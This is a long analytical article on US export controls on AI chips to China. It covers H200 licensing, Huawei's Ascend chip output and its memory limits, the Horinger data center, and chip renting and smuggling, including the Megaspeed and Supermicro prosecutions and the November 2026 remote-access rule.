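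American chips probably displaced few Chinese ones in 2026, since prices would not have tripled if buyers had a good substitute. Beijing's import rationing reduced displacement further, because companies could use H200s for training, where Chinese chips are weakest, while domestic chipmakers kept the customers who needed chips to run models.

Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, thinks Beijing refused the rest because it would rather create demand for Chinese chips than keep relying on better ones from Nvidia, according to Technopolis News. Supporters of the sales can fairly take this as a sign that they were right about the danger to Huawei, since a government with no such worry would be unlikely to leave hundreds of thousands of useful chips in a warehouse. But it also means the policy doesn't work. The United States can't make China dependent on its chips if the Chinese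 government knows about the plan, which Lutnick had announced on television, and can stop the chips at the border.

American policy also gave Chinese companies good reasons not to rely on Nvidia. They lost access to the H20 in April 2025 and regained it in July. In 2026 they got licences for the H200, and then Nvidia stopped shipping it. Dependence on Nvidia would give the United States the leverage some officials hoped for only if Chinese companies believed it might cut off supply, and companies that believed this would look for another supplier.

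### How much would the sales have added?

Opponents wanted to keep computing power away from Chinese developers so that the United States would stay ahead. The lag formula gives a rough estimate of how much the chips would help a company that already has the equivalent of 100,000 H100s, if the frontier's effective compute grows 15- to 50-fold a year. Another 10,000 H200s, about what several companies received, would shorten its lag by 9 to 13 days. The full American allowance of 100,000 would double its computing power and shorten the lag by two to three months.

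Ten thousand H200s are still enough to train a leading model of 2023, though a run of 10²⁶ operations would take them most of a year. A company that adds them to a cluster reserved for training may gain more than the calculation suggests, since much of its existing computing power is probably busy serving customers.

BIS approved enough H200s to make a real difference, but the Chinese government turned most of them away, so the small effect in 2026 doesn't show that the sales are harmless. If Beijing changed its mind and Nvidia resumed shipments, the opponents' worry would apply to hundreds of thousands of chips. But opponents have to explain why China would refuse so much computing power if it matters as much as they think. Beijing may accept a delay of a few months to build a stronger chip industry. It may also know that its companies have other sources. Technopolis News reports that every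 leading Chinese model shows signs of having been trained, possibly in data centers abroad, on Nvidia's Grace Blackwell systems, which the United States has never allowed China to buy.

Chinese companies can also buy weaker chips that need no licence. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards with a total list price of over $35 billion, AsiaOne reports, nearly 15 times what Nvidia earned from licensed Hopper chips in its last reported quarter. If each card reached the 4,800 TPP threshold, together they would match the computing power of about 900,000 H100s, roughly as much as BIS licensed between December and May, though the real figure is probably lower. Nvidia's recent workstation cards also lack the fast links that large training runs need. They are better suited to running models, which Beijing wants Chinese chips to do. In September 2025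 Chinese regulators told companies to stop buying an earlier card of this kind, the RTX Pro 6000D, so these orders may also have trouble clearing Chinese customs.

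## China's own AI chips

To turn away American chips, China's government needs Chinese companies to make enough of their own. Most would have to come from Huawei, the telecoms and phone company, which Epoch AI assumes supplies about 80% of the computing power in Chinese-designed AI chips. Huawei calls its AI chips Ascend. To replace Nvidia's products, Huawei needs a factory that can print dense circuits, a supply of fast memory, a way to package the circuits and memory together, links between thousands of chips, and software that developers are willing to use. US export controls mainly affect the circuits and the memory.

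### Printing the circuits

The most advanced factories print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines for this, and export controls have kept them out of China. SMIC, which manufactures chips for Huawei, uses an older type of machine and exposes the same layer several times to get finer patterns. This is slower and leaves more room for error. Since October 2022, BIS has also restricted American tools and services for Chinese factories that make advanced chips.

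SMIC has made progress anyway. Its best mass-production process fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, according to Epoch AI. The TSMC process that Nvidia uses for its new Rubin chips fits 224 million, and Epoch AI expects TSMC to keep a roughly twofold lead until 2030.

SMIC also gets fewer working chips from each wafer. SemiAnalysis blames inexperience, export controls and the size of the Ascend chips. Defects occur more or less at random, so a larger piece of silicon is more likely to contain one. Epoch AI calculates that if 70% of phone chips measuring 137 square millimetres work, only 12% of chips measuring 800 would. The same formula gives 18% at 665 square millimetres, the size of each of the two pieces of silicon in the Ascend 910C, Huawei's main AI chip of 2025. It gives 35% at 400 square millimetres, the size of the pieces in the 2026 model, the Ascend 950. At that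 defect rate, the smaller design would yield about twice as much working silicon per wafer, but each chip would be weaker.

Huawei could use larger pieces in 2025 because many of them came from TSMC. Epoch AI reports that Huawei got around the controls in 2024 by buying about $500 million of TSMC wafers through an intermediary, Sophgo. The 910C was therefore a Chinese design that depended heavily on foreign factories.

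### Memory and packaging

High-bandwidth memory is currently the main limit on Huawei's output. Manufacturers make it by stacking thin memory chips and running thousands of connections through them. Before US controls on this memory took effect, Chinese companies stockpiled roughly 13 million stacks, mostly for Huawei. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026.

CXMT, China's largest memory maker, is only beginning to replace it. SemiAnalysis expects CXMT to increase its high-bandwidth memory production from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 at the end of 2026 and 100,000 at the end of 2028. Even so, Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory in 2026 as Huawei can get from Chinese suppliers. It expects the ratio to fall to 11 by 2028.

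Huawei seems to have designed the Ascend 950 around this shortage. A language model can read many pieces of a prompt at once, so slow memory does little harm while it reads, as in training. Huawei therefore sells the 950PR for reading prompts and probably gives it a cheaper, more plentiful type of memory. It saves its high-bandwidth memory for the 950DT, which is better suited to writing answers.

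Packaging, which places the processor and memory side by side on a base with very dense wiring, is less of a problem because China has large companies with decades of experience in assembling chips. Huawei also plans to stack two layers of processor circuits, which would increase density without finer printing. The machines that bond the layers are mostly outside US controls. China's share of sales at the Dutch firm Besi, which makes some of these machines, rose from about 27% in the first half of 2025 to 45% in the fourth quarter.

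Huawei is first using stacking in a 2026 phone chip, which it says has 54% more transistors per square millimetre as a result. A phone chip draws perhaps 10 watts while an Ascend draws hundreds, so stacked Ascends would be much harder to cool. Epoch AI does not expect a stacked Ascend before 2030, two years after Nvidia's first stacked chips.

### How the chips compare

| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) |
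|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910C (2025) | 12,000 | 3.2 |
| Ascend 950PR (2026) | 8,000 | 1.6 |
| Ascend 950DT (2026) | 8,000 | 4.0 |
| Nvidia H100 (2022) | 15,800 | 3.35 |
| Nvidia H200 (2024) | 15,800 | 4.8 |
| Nvidia B300 (2025) | 54,000 | 8.0 |

The 950 has a lower TPP than the 910C because Huawei reduced the amount of silicon. Its TPP is about half the H100's and less than a sixth of the B300's. Its advantages over the 910C include support for 8-bit and 4-bit number formats, which save memory and speed up inference. The gap with Nvidia is much smaller in memory bandwidth, where the 950DT has half as much as the B300. Epoch AI assumes that the 950DT costs about $20,000 and the B300 $40,000. At those prices, buyers get the same bandwidth per dollar from either chip but 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar from the B300.

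Huawei has brought forward its next training chip, the 960DT, by nine months to early 2027 and promises twice the performance, according to *华为全联接大会* (董, 2026), a report on Huawei's September conference. But Nvidia is improving faster. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's lead in arithmetic speed per chip to grow from about 7-fold to 17.5-fold in 2027. It also expects that none of Huawei's Ascend chips will come close to Nvidia's B200, a chip from late 2024, until late 2028.

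### Linking more, weaker chips

Huawei tries to make up for weaker chips by using more of them. Eric Xu, one of its rotating chairmen, has acknowledged that a single Ascend chip lags behind Nvidia's but argues that large clusters compensate, according to Yicai Global's *China's Huawei to Debut Flagship Supernode at WAIC* (2026).

The best-known example is Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, a 2025 system that links 384 Ascend 910C chips across 16 racks with optical cables. Nvidia's comparable system, the GB200 NVL72, has 72 chips in one rack. With more than five times as many chips, Huawei's system has about 1.6 times the computing power and twice the memory bandwidth. It draws about 560 kilowatts, almost four times as much as Nvidia's, according to heise's *Huawei competes against Nvidia with many chips*. It therefore uses nearly two and a half times as much electricity for the same amount of computation.

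Some of that power goes into the links. Huawei's planned Ascend 960 system will use 5,500 optical units of a new type instead of 48,000 conventional ones. 董 reports that this will save more than 550 kilowatts. That is about as much as an entire CloudMatrix 384 uses.

Larger systems also have slower connections between distant chips. In Nvidia's rack, all 72 chips can exchange data at full speed at once. Huawei's Ascend 950 system can link up to 8,192 chips, in racks of 64 and groups of 1,024. Each chip can send a terabyte per second into the network, but data for a chip in another group must pass through several shared links that may be congested. Epoch AI thinks this design could still work well for models divided into many "experts", of which only a few handle any given piece of text. The experts can run on different chips and exchange many small messages, so the speed of each link matters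 less.

China can probably afford the electricity. For each H100's worth of computing power, an Ascend cluster uses about 18,000 kilowatt-hours a year, based on Epoch AI's figures for a Huawei data center in Inner Mongolia. That electricity would cost about $900 a year at an assumed five US cents per kilowatt-hour, compared with $40,000 for two 950DTs to do the same work. Getting enough power to one site is the larger difficulty, but *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (Yew and Wen, 2026) describes China's rapid expansion of its power supply as its main advantage over the United States. Cheap electricity helps Huawei tolerate inefficient chips but doesn't increase the supply of them.

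### How many chips Huawei makes

SemiAnalysis puts Huawei's output at 507,000 Ascends in 2024 and 805,000 in 2025. For 2026, Epoch AI's central estimate is 1.5 million, the same number that Huawei expected to ship according to the Wall Street Journal. Epoch AI reached its figure by working out how many chips each source of memory could support:

| Chip | Units in 2026 | Source of memory |
|---|---|---|
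| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably Chinese |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign stockpile, stretched by earlier smuggling |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese high-bandwidth memory |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled high-bandwidth memory |

Together these chips equal 880,000 H100s. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to sell 5.9 million chips in 2026, equal to 23 million H100s. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) puts the difference at about 25-fold. Huawei's output would be under 4% of Nvidia's in the central estimate and 6% at the top of the range. The estimate of smuggled memory is the least certain number. Epoch AI inferred it from unusually high revenue at two distributors of Samsung products and calls it highly speculative.

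Much of the disagreement about Huawei's output comes from counting different chips. Epoch AI expects Huawei's output to stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028, but it counts only chips with Chinese high-bandwidth memory. In 2026 those are 240,000 950DTs, equivalent to about 120,000 H100s. Adding the 950PRs, which China can probably also supply with memory, raises the total to about 500,000 H100 equivalents, or 2% of Nvidia's output. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, argues that even a hundredfold increase by 2027 would not bring Huawei to half of Nvidia's output. This is plausible if it counts only the 950DTs, but not if it counts Huawei's whole output of 880,000 H100 equivalents, because a hundred times that is almost four times what Nvidia will sell in 2026.

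The estimates also depend on how quickly CXMT grows. In an optimistic case, China's production of high-bandwidth memory rises 18-fold between the end of 2026 and the end of 2030. Epoch AI calculates that Huawei could in that case make the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100s in 2030, less than a fifth of Nvidia's expected output in 2028.

Huawei can't meet demand for its Ascend chips even in China, and it admitted at its September conference that supply was falling short (Peddie, 2026, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*). *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026) reported the same month that Huawei had put off selling the chips worldwide. It still planned to rent them to foreign customers through its cloud service from 30 November (TechNode, 2026, *Huawei sets commercial launch dates for Ascend 950 AI cluster cloud service*). For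 now, a country that loses access to Nvidia's chips may be able to rent some Ascend chips but probably can't fill a large data center with them.

### The Horinger data center

One of China's largest AI data centers is a Huawei campus in Horinger, Inner Mongolia. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026), written for Epoch AI, estimates the campus's computing power, mostly from satellite images. AI servers give off far more heat than ordinary ones, so Cottier and Bye looked for buildings with many cooling towers. They excluded one of the campus's three zones, where the buildings look nearly identical but have little cooling equipment, and were left with four buildings.

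Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) calculates from the type, size and number of cooling units that these four buildings could support 286 megawatts of computing equipment. One satellite image showed water vapour above a cooling tower, and another showed coloured "ghosts" of the fans, which appear when a fan moves while the satellite is taking the picture. Three buildings, with a combined 170 megawatts, seemed to be running.

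The images can't show which chips are inside. Cottier and Bye assumed that Huawei installs chips about four months after selling them, so each building would contain the models on sale at that time. From this, they estimated about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs, equal to 81,000 H100s. The 90% confidence interval runs from 36,000 to 141,000.

Horinger has about 7% of the computing power of the world's largest AI data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Uncertainty about Horinger's capacity alone means the figure could be anywhere from 3% to 12%. The researchers searched China's main data center regions and found only two sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger, though they could have missed a well-hidden cluster or one spread over several ordinary-looking buildings.

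Horinger also uses more power for the same computing because its chips are weaker. Its servers need about 2.1 kilowatts to match the computing power of one H100, while an H100 itself needs roughly 1.4 kilowatts including cooling. Epoch AI expects a new building with 950DTs to open there in early 2028, and its projections imply 3.6 kilowatts per H100-equivalent in that building. This comparison slightly understates the 950DT's performance, because TPP doesn't count its greater memory bandwidth.

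### Moving a model to Huawei's software

Developers usually write models in a general framework such as PyTorch, which calls small programs, known as kernels, to carry out each operation on the chip. Most kernels for Nvidia's chips use its CUDA software. Huawei's equivalent, CANN, already has kernels for common operations, but developers have to rewrite their own, and leading developers write many for speed.

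They also have to divide the model across chips differently, because an Ascend has less computing power and different links to other chips. They may need to convert the parameters too, since the 910C doesn't support the 8-bit floating-point format that many recent models use. Finally, they have to check that both versions give nearly the same results and find out why if they don't. Epoch AI describes the software for Chinese chips as bug-prone, unstable and poorly documented, so this can take a long time.

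Software greatly affects how fast the same hardware runs. SemiAnalysis measured an Nvidia system producing 1,920 tokens per second per chip with one inference program and 9,228 with another. Developers reported in early 2025 that Huawei's 910C reached 60% of the H100's inference speed, and more with hand-written kernels, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei adds DeepSeek-optimized inference support for its Ascend AI GPUs*.

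Huawei has tried to make the move easier by publishing much of CANN's code and making CANN work with PyTorch and other popular tools. The Ascend 950 can also run code organised as thousands of small threads, as CUDA programs are, which earlier Ascend chips could not do.

### Training is harder than running models

During a training run, thousands of chips work in step for weeks, so one failed chip can delay all the others. Small errors in the arithmetic can also build up until the model stops improving. A company running a finished model can divide its users among many independent copies, so a fault affects only some users.

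DeepSeek ran into these problems when it tried to train its R2 model on Ascends. According to Epoch AI, Huawei sent engineers to help, but they couldn't complete a training run, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips. Huawei said its chips helped train DeepSeek's V4, released in April 2026, but how much they contributed isn't known, according to Quartz (2026).

Other developers have since trained large models on Ascends. Open Source For You's *Huawei Open Sources 505B openPangu AI, Drops Weights And Code* (2026) reports that Huawei pretrained a 505-billion-parameter model entirely on the 910B. A team that included Huawei used 910Cs to post-train DeepSeek's V4-Pro, refining the model after its main training run (OODA Loop's *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in major leap for China’s AI self-reliance*). China Telecom used 8,192 910Cs to train a 285-billion-parameter model, according to an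 AI-generated article, 金融界's *DeepSeek开源昇腾平台生产级推理代码，披露线上运行数据* (2026).

Training on Ascends is therefore possible, but these examples don't show that it is efficient. China Telecom's cluster had the computing power of only about 6,200 H100s, and Huawei could assign the engineers who built the chips to its own model. DeepSeek, which can compare both kinds of hardware, still prefers Ascends for inference. It plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs in Inner Mongolia to serve users and has no current plans to train on them, according to a Bloomberg report summarised by TechNode (2026). That is half of the 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026, and together they would match Horinger's current computing power.

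DeepSeek is already using some of these chips. On 1 December it published the code it uses to run V4.1 Flash, one of its cheaper models, on Huawei's hardware, and said Ascend 950 chips were handling substantial live traffic (TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026)). Over a two-hour period, the median user waited 277 milliseconds for an answer to begin and then received about 138 pieces of text per second.

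Those are good speeds for prompts that averaged 98,000 pieces of text, about the length of a novel. But DeepSeek had already processed and stored 97.2% of that text from earlier requests, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek开源华为昇腾推理代码* (2026), so the chips read only about 2,800 new pieces per request. All large providers store text this way, but a customer who sends a long new document would wait longer.

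DeepSeek also calculated that each Ascend could bring in about 118 yuan ($16) an hour at off-peak prices. 金融界 gives 318 yuan for an unnamed competing product. If that product is Nvidia's B300, the Ascend brings in 37% as much with 15% of the TPP and half the memory bandwidth. That would fit the view that Huawei's chips are not as far behind in inference as their TPP suggests.

### Did the controls create this industry?

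China wanted its own chips long before the United States restricted exports of AI chips. Its government set up a national investment fund for semiconductors in 2014 and made them a priority of its "Made in China 2025" plan a year later. Huawei launched its first Ascend AI chip in 2018, four years before the October 2022 controls.

Huawei did not originally plan to make the chips in China, though. TSMC manufactured its leading processors until US rules cut off the supply in 2020, a year after the United States put Huawei on the Entity List. According to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek直击核心，交出了国产芯片最需要的命脉* (2026), that listing was when Chinese technology companies understood how easily they could lose foreign suppliers. Xu said at Huawei's 2025 conference that the controls had forced the company to build a domestic supply chain (Forrester's *Huawei Connect 2025*). Huawei has an interest in presenting itself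 this way, but it did keep using TSMC's silicon and Korean memory for as long as it could get them, which supports the claim.

Export controls on Nvidia's chips have since brought Huawei customers, as have China's own import restrictions, but controls on chipmaking equipment and memory limit how many chips it can sell. Huawei already cannot meet demand, so more customers add little to its output in the short term.

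The effect on software may last longer. When Nvidia's chips were easy to buy, a company like DeepSeek had little reason to have its engineers rewrite kernels for CANN or find its bugs. Now that the chips are scarce, it does, and what DeepSeek learns helps Huawei improve its next chips. DeepSeek has published its code, so other Chinese developers can use it too, and the code would remain available even if the United States lifted the controls.

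## Rented and smuggled chips

Since neither Huawei nor licensed imports have met China's demand, Chinese developers have also used American chips that BIS never approved for them. They rented chips in other countries, bought them through foreign subsidiaries, or got them from smugglers. Smuggling was always illegal, but renting was generally legal until November 2026. It is harder to say whether the subsidiaries' purchases were legal, because for a year many exporters did not know which rules BIS was enforcing.

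### Why renting was legal

US export law mainly controls where goods, software and technical knowledge go. In 2009 BIS issued an opinion that its regulations did not cover supplying computing capacity over a network, and reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Malaysian cloud company could therefore rent Nvidia's best chips to a developer in Beijing, although BIS would almost certainly have refused a licence to ship them there. The company still had to refuse blacklisted customers and prohibited uses.

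Renting also left the United States with some control, which it lacks over chips inside China. A cloud company can count the chips a customer uses and cut off access, and it needs American suppliers to expand. But once a Chinese developer has trained a model abroad, it can copy the model to China and keep it after the rental ends. Threatening to cut off access is therefore less effective against training than against a service that needs the chips every day.

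Introl's *Remote Access Security Act*, a company blog post, reports that the Chinese firm INF Tech rented 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Indonesia, and that Tencent secured 15,000 through contracts worth $1.2 billion with Datasection, a Japanese provider. If Tencent's chips are B200s, they have about as much computing power as 34,000 H100s, which is more than three times that of the roughly 10,000 H200s Tencent had received under licence by August 2026.

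ByteDance may have planned for much more. Harithas expected it to lease 628 megawatts of data center capacity in Malaysia by 2027, which could power about 450,000 H100s if the company used all of it for AI. The forecast doesn't count actual chips, but it suggests that renting could have become as important as smuggling. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* calls remote access "a path of least resistance" for companies that can't import the chips.

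### What the November 2026 rule changes

BIS kept its view that renting out a chip isn't an export, but put a condition on supplying the chip. A company now needs a licence to export, re-export or transfer an advanced chip if it knows that the chip will go into a data center that gives companies from the excluded tier access to more than 12 million TPP. Whether a customer belongs to that tier depends on the headquarters test.

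The condition still applies after the chip is sold. If a data center in Thailand buys chips for local customers and later rents them to Alibaba, its owner or operator needs a licence for the change of use. Morrison Foerster also notes that the rule has no minimum share of American content, so US law covers a foreign-made server even if the controlled chip is only a small part of its value.

The threshold equals about 760 H100s or 330 B200s. At 40% of peak speed, 760 H100s would need just over a year to train a leading 2023 model and more than ten years to complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations. A Chinese company can therefore still rent enough chips for research and modest commercial services, but far too few for frontier training. Tencent's 15,000 Blackwells would be about 45 times the threshold.

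BIS counts data centers together if they share resources and balance work as a single system. Otherwise an operator could split a large cluster among several buildings and treat each one as small. Morrison Foerster expects the threshold and the method of adding up sites to be important subjects in the public comments.

Above the threshold, BIS reviews applications case by case, whereas it presumes denial for the same chips in data centers that Chinese companies own abroad. How much renting the rule stops will depend on how many licences officials grant, and the rule gives them a lot of discretion.

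Commercial recommender systems, which choose the videos or products that a user sees, are exempt because BIS does not consider them a comparable security threat. Operators must meet reporting and due-diligence conditions, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026). ByteDance is an obvious beneficiary, since TikTok depends on recommendations. But chips that rank videos can also train language models, and an inspector can't tell which they are doing by looking at the building, so BIS will have to rely on the operator's records of how the chips were used.

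Data centers that already served such customers have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to get a licence. If they continue without one, they "face future export restrictions". The threat is serious for a cloud company that wants Nvidia's next chips, but much less so for one that already has the chips it needs. Morrison Foerster finds some of the rule's claims about the legal status of earlier rentals "contestable", so BIS may have trouble punishing companies for what they did before November.

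The rule seems to leave out data centers inside the United States, because selling a chip to an American buyer within the country is not an export. A week before the rule took effect, senators urged the Commerce Department to address Chinese companies' U.S. subsidiaries, remote access, and smuggling. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House of Representatives passed and sent to the Senate, would go further than the rule by treating some kinds of remote access as exports.

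Beijing called the controls "economic coercion". President Trump then made the policy sound much stricter than it is. He told reporters on 20 November that the United States was "not allowing data centers to go into other countries", adding that he had not yet briefed his own officials. The rule allows data centers abroad and exempts American companies from the new licence requirement for Malaysia and the four other listed countries.

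### Purchases by Chinese subsidiaries

Chinese companies that wanted to own the chips could also try to buy them through foreign subsidiaries. When BIS stopped enforcing the Diffusion Rule in May 2025, some sellers seem to have concluded that the 2023 headquarters test had lapsed too, and that they could supply those subsidiaries without a licence.

On 29 May 2026, an anonymous paper began to circulate in Washington with the warning that "the floodgates have quietly opened". On Sunday 31 May, BIS said in published guidance that the test still applied. A spokesperson told Freifeld and Potkin of Reuters that the bureau was clarifying requirements "in place since 2023".

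Others thought BIS had created a real gap. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, believed that Chinese companies had been buying Blackwell chips this way, "very likely at scale". Administration officials spent the following week arguing over whether its policy had left the loophole open, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026). Nvidia said the guidance changed nothing for it, because the government had separately ordered it by letter to get licences for these sales. But such letters bind only the companies that receive them, and many buyers get Nvidia's chips from server makers and distributors.

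BIS has the better legal argument, since a press release about enforcement can't repeal a regulation, but its critics may still be right about what happened. Asia Times reports that Chinese firms' foreign units had bought high-end Nvidia servers freely before the guidance. An industry source told Reuters that the total was hundreds of thousands of chips. If that meant 200,000 B200s, they would be equivalent to about 456,000 H100s, but the estimate comes from one anonymous person.

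The guidance did little about chips already delivered. Greenberg Traurig's *‘Enforcement Pause’ Has Limits* explains that genuine data center operators could keep using and servicing those chips until further notice, although BIS reminded companies that they could report their own violations. McGuire pointed to another gap, the suspended requirement for chip factories to check more carefully for Chinese front companies. The November rule tightened those checks.

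### How many chips smugglers moved

Researchers have tried to estimate the number of smuggled chips from the chips that go missing outside China and the ones on sale inside it.

In a 2025 study for the Washington think tank CNAS, Grunewald and Fist examined the Chinese market for controlled chips. They found 132 listings on three online marketplaces. Where sellers described their stock, server listings averaged about 1,200 chips and listings for separate cards averaged about 400, which implied a total of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024. Sellers may exaggerate, and several may advertise the same chips, so Grunewald and Fist combined these data with press reports in a statistical model. ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, later extended their estimate to 2025.

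Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimated smuggling from both ends of the chain. For the market inside China, it multiplied the number of sellers by the number of chips each sold in a year, using 2024 ranges of 38 to 150 sellers and 204 to 12,000 chips per seller. The middle of those ranges, about 75 sellers with 1,600 chips each, gives roughly 120,000 chips a year. Epoch AI then added an allowance for buyers who arranged their own smuggling and estimated a total of 700,000 H100-equivalents for 2024 and 2025.

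For its other estimate, Epoch AI collected court cases and press investigations involving about 157,000 chips, equivalent to 282,000 H100s. It lowered this number because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China, then raised it to account for undetected smuggling, arriving at 530,000 H100-equivalents. It then combined the two estimates, giving more weight to the one based on court cases and investigations.

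| Source | Period | Central estimate | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 20,000–800,000 |
| ChinaTalk | Through 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | Through 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000–1.6 million |

The agreement among the three estimates is weaker evidence than it seems, because they share assumptions. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI borrowed the CNAS ranges for sellers and sales, so an error in CNAS's assumptions would affect all three. Epoch AI also has little evidence about how much smuggling goes undetected. It assumes that journalists and investigators find about a quarter of it, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. If they find only a tenth, Epoch AI would need to multiply the known cases by ten instead of four.

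Two cases, Supermicro and Megaspeed, make up 89% of the computing power in Epoch AI's list. Epoch AI treated them as separate in April, but the Justice Department has since connected them. If some chips appear in both cases, the known total is too high.

Trade statistics provide a more independent check on the scale of smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Smuggling could explain the gap because Chinese law does not forbid the sale of these chips, so smugglers have less reason to hide them from Chinese customs than from Malaysian customs. At the prices in the Supermicro case, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents. Trade statistics often disagree for innocent reasons, such as goods passing through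 a third country, but a gap this large supports the view that smugglers moved hundreds of thousands of chips.

Records of individual shipments account for far less. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit networks, found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips to mainland China and Hong Kong through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025, worth about $13.4 million. It also found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted chips in about six months. Most of the buyers had ties to the government and the defence industry. C4ADS counted only chips that the records explicitly named, so its figures are a minimum.

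Epoch AI's central estimate implies that smuggled chips provided about a third of China's computing power at the end of 2025. Under the lag formula, losing that third would have set Chinese developers back by 1.2 to 1.8 months, assuming the frontier's effective compute grows 15- to 50-fold a year.

### Megaspeed and the Supermicro case

The largest US prosecution began in March 2026 with the arrest of Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder of the American server maker Supermicro. Prosecutors allege that he led a $2.5 billion scheme to send the company's servers to China through a sham company in Southeast Asia. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and prosecutors have not charged Supermicro, according to Fortune (2026). Epoch AI notes that in the indictment, prosecutors explicitly trace only $510 million of servers to China, in April and May 2025, though they also allege that most of the servers went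 there.

On 8 December 2026 the Justice Department added Shuwei "Sam" Shao, a Chinese executive, as a defendant. It alleges that Shao paid for servers on behalf of Megaspeed, the Singapore-based cloud company, and its customers, and coordinated the servers' shipment to China. This appears to be the first time US prosecutors have officially linked Megaspeed to smuggling (Oreskovic, 2026, *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed*). Prosecutors also allege that some of Megaspeed's customers had ties to the Chinese military. Shao faces up to 30 years in prison, but he and another defendant, Ruei-Tsang Chang, are fugitives (Scribner, 2026, *DOJ alleges new Megaspeed ties to Nvidia chip smuggling scheme*).

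The case of Megaspeed shows how hard it can be to distinguish smuggling from legal renting. The company imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025, but Nvidia could account for only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The other 50,000 or so may have gone to China, although Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none did. Customers in China appeared to be remotely using at least some of the chips that stayed in Malaysia and Indonesia, according to a New York Times investigation described by Cherney. Such remote use was generally legal at the time.

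The government took a long time to act. The Commerce Department opened its investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for records in May 2025. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the next month, and BIS agents inspected a site in Singapore with local police. The Justice Department then took over and named Megaspeed in an indictment 18 months later. House Democrats have asked whether officials ever halted the investigation and whether Nvidia contacted the investigators.

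Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data center company spun off from a Chinese gaming firm in 2023, bought about $2 billion of Nvidia chips. In October 2025, the New York Times reported that US officials were investigating whether the company had helped China evade export controls. Megaspeed said it complied with the law, and Nvidia said it had found no evidence that the chips were diverted.

Most other cases are much smaller. Epoch AI estimates that 1,776 H100s reached China, based on the plea deal in a case involving the company Hao Global. US authorities also stopped two alleged attempts to smuggle ten supercomputers with H100s and 50 separate H200s. In Singapore, a fraud case over Nvidia servers began in 2025 with an anonymous tip. The Singaporean government said the investigation was independent and did not come from an American request, according to Fortune (2025).

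### Russia and Iran

Russia and Iran are also in the excluded tier, but neither has an equivalent of Huawei or SMIC. Russian companies designed their own processors but relied on TSMC to make the best ones until sanctions ended that in 2022, and Iran has no factory that can make modern AI chips. Both countries therefore depend much more on smuggling, renting and whatever China will sell them. In 2024 Bloomberg reported that an Indian drug company had shipped Russia about 1,100 of Dell's AI servers, worth roughly $300 million. If each server held eight chips, the total would be nearly 9,000, about 1% of the number that Epoch AI estimates were smuggled to China. But if they were H100s in a single cluster, they could train a leading model of 2023 in about five weeks, so even a relatively small number of smuggled chips can matter to a country with few of its own. The November rule applies to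 Russian and Iranian customers on the same terms as Chinese ones. It can't do much about chips that Huawei rents to them, but Huawei does not yet have enough even for China.

### Can BIS enforce the rule?

The rule will probably work best against large, open contracts. A $1.2 billion deal for 15,000 chips is hard to hide, and a provider such as Datasection risks losing its supply of American chips if it ignores BIS. These contracts also matter most for training frontier models, which requires thousands of chips working together in one place.

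BIS will find it much harder to catch customers who hide their ownership. The licence requirement depends on what the supplier knows, so BIS expects exporters and data centers to investigate who directly or indirectly controls their customers. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the existing controls need compulsory customer checks like those banks carry out. A small cloud company may lack the staff to trace ownership through a chain of foreign companies, and it may be reluctant to look for reasons to refuse a good customer.

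BIS has few people to check their work. As recently as 2023, it had one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia. If another case takes as long as Megaspeed's, a developer could train several models before prosecutors file charges.

The rule could also increase smuggling. When the United States blocked the H20 in April 2025, smugglers brought more than $1 billion of AI chips into China over the next three months, according to the Financial Times. A Chinese company that loses its rented chips in Malaysia may be willing to pay more for smuggled ones, but these are unlikely to replace everything it loses. The price of an H200 server in mainland China had already tripled in the year to October 2026, which suggests smugglers were not keeping up with demand even before the rule.

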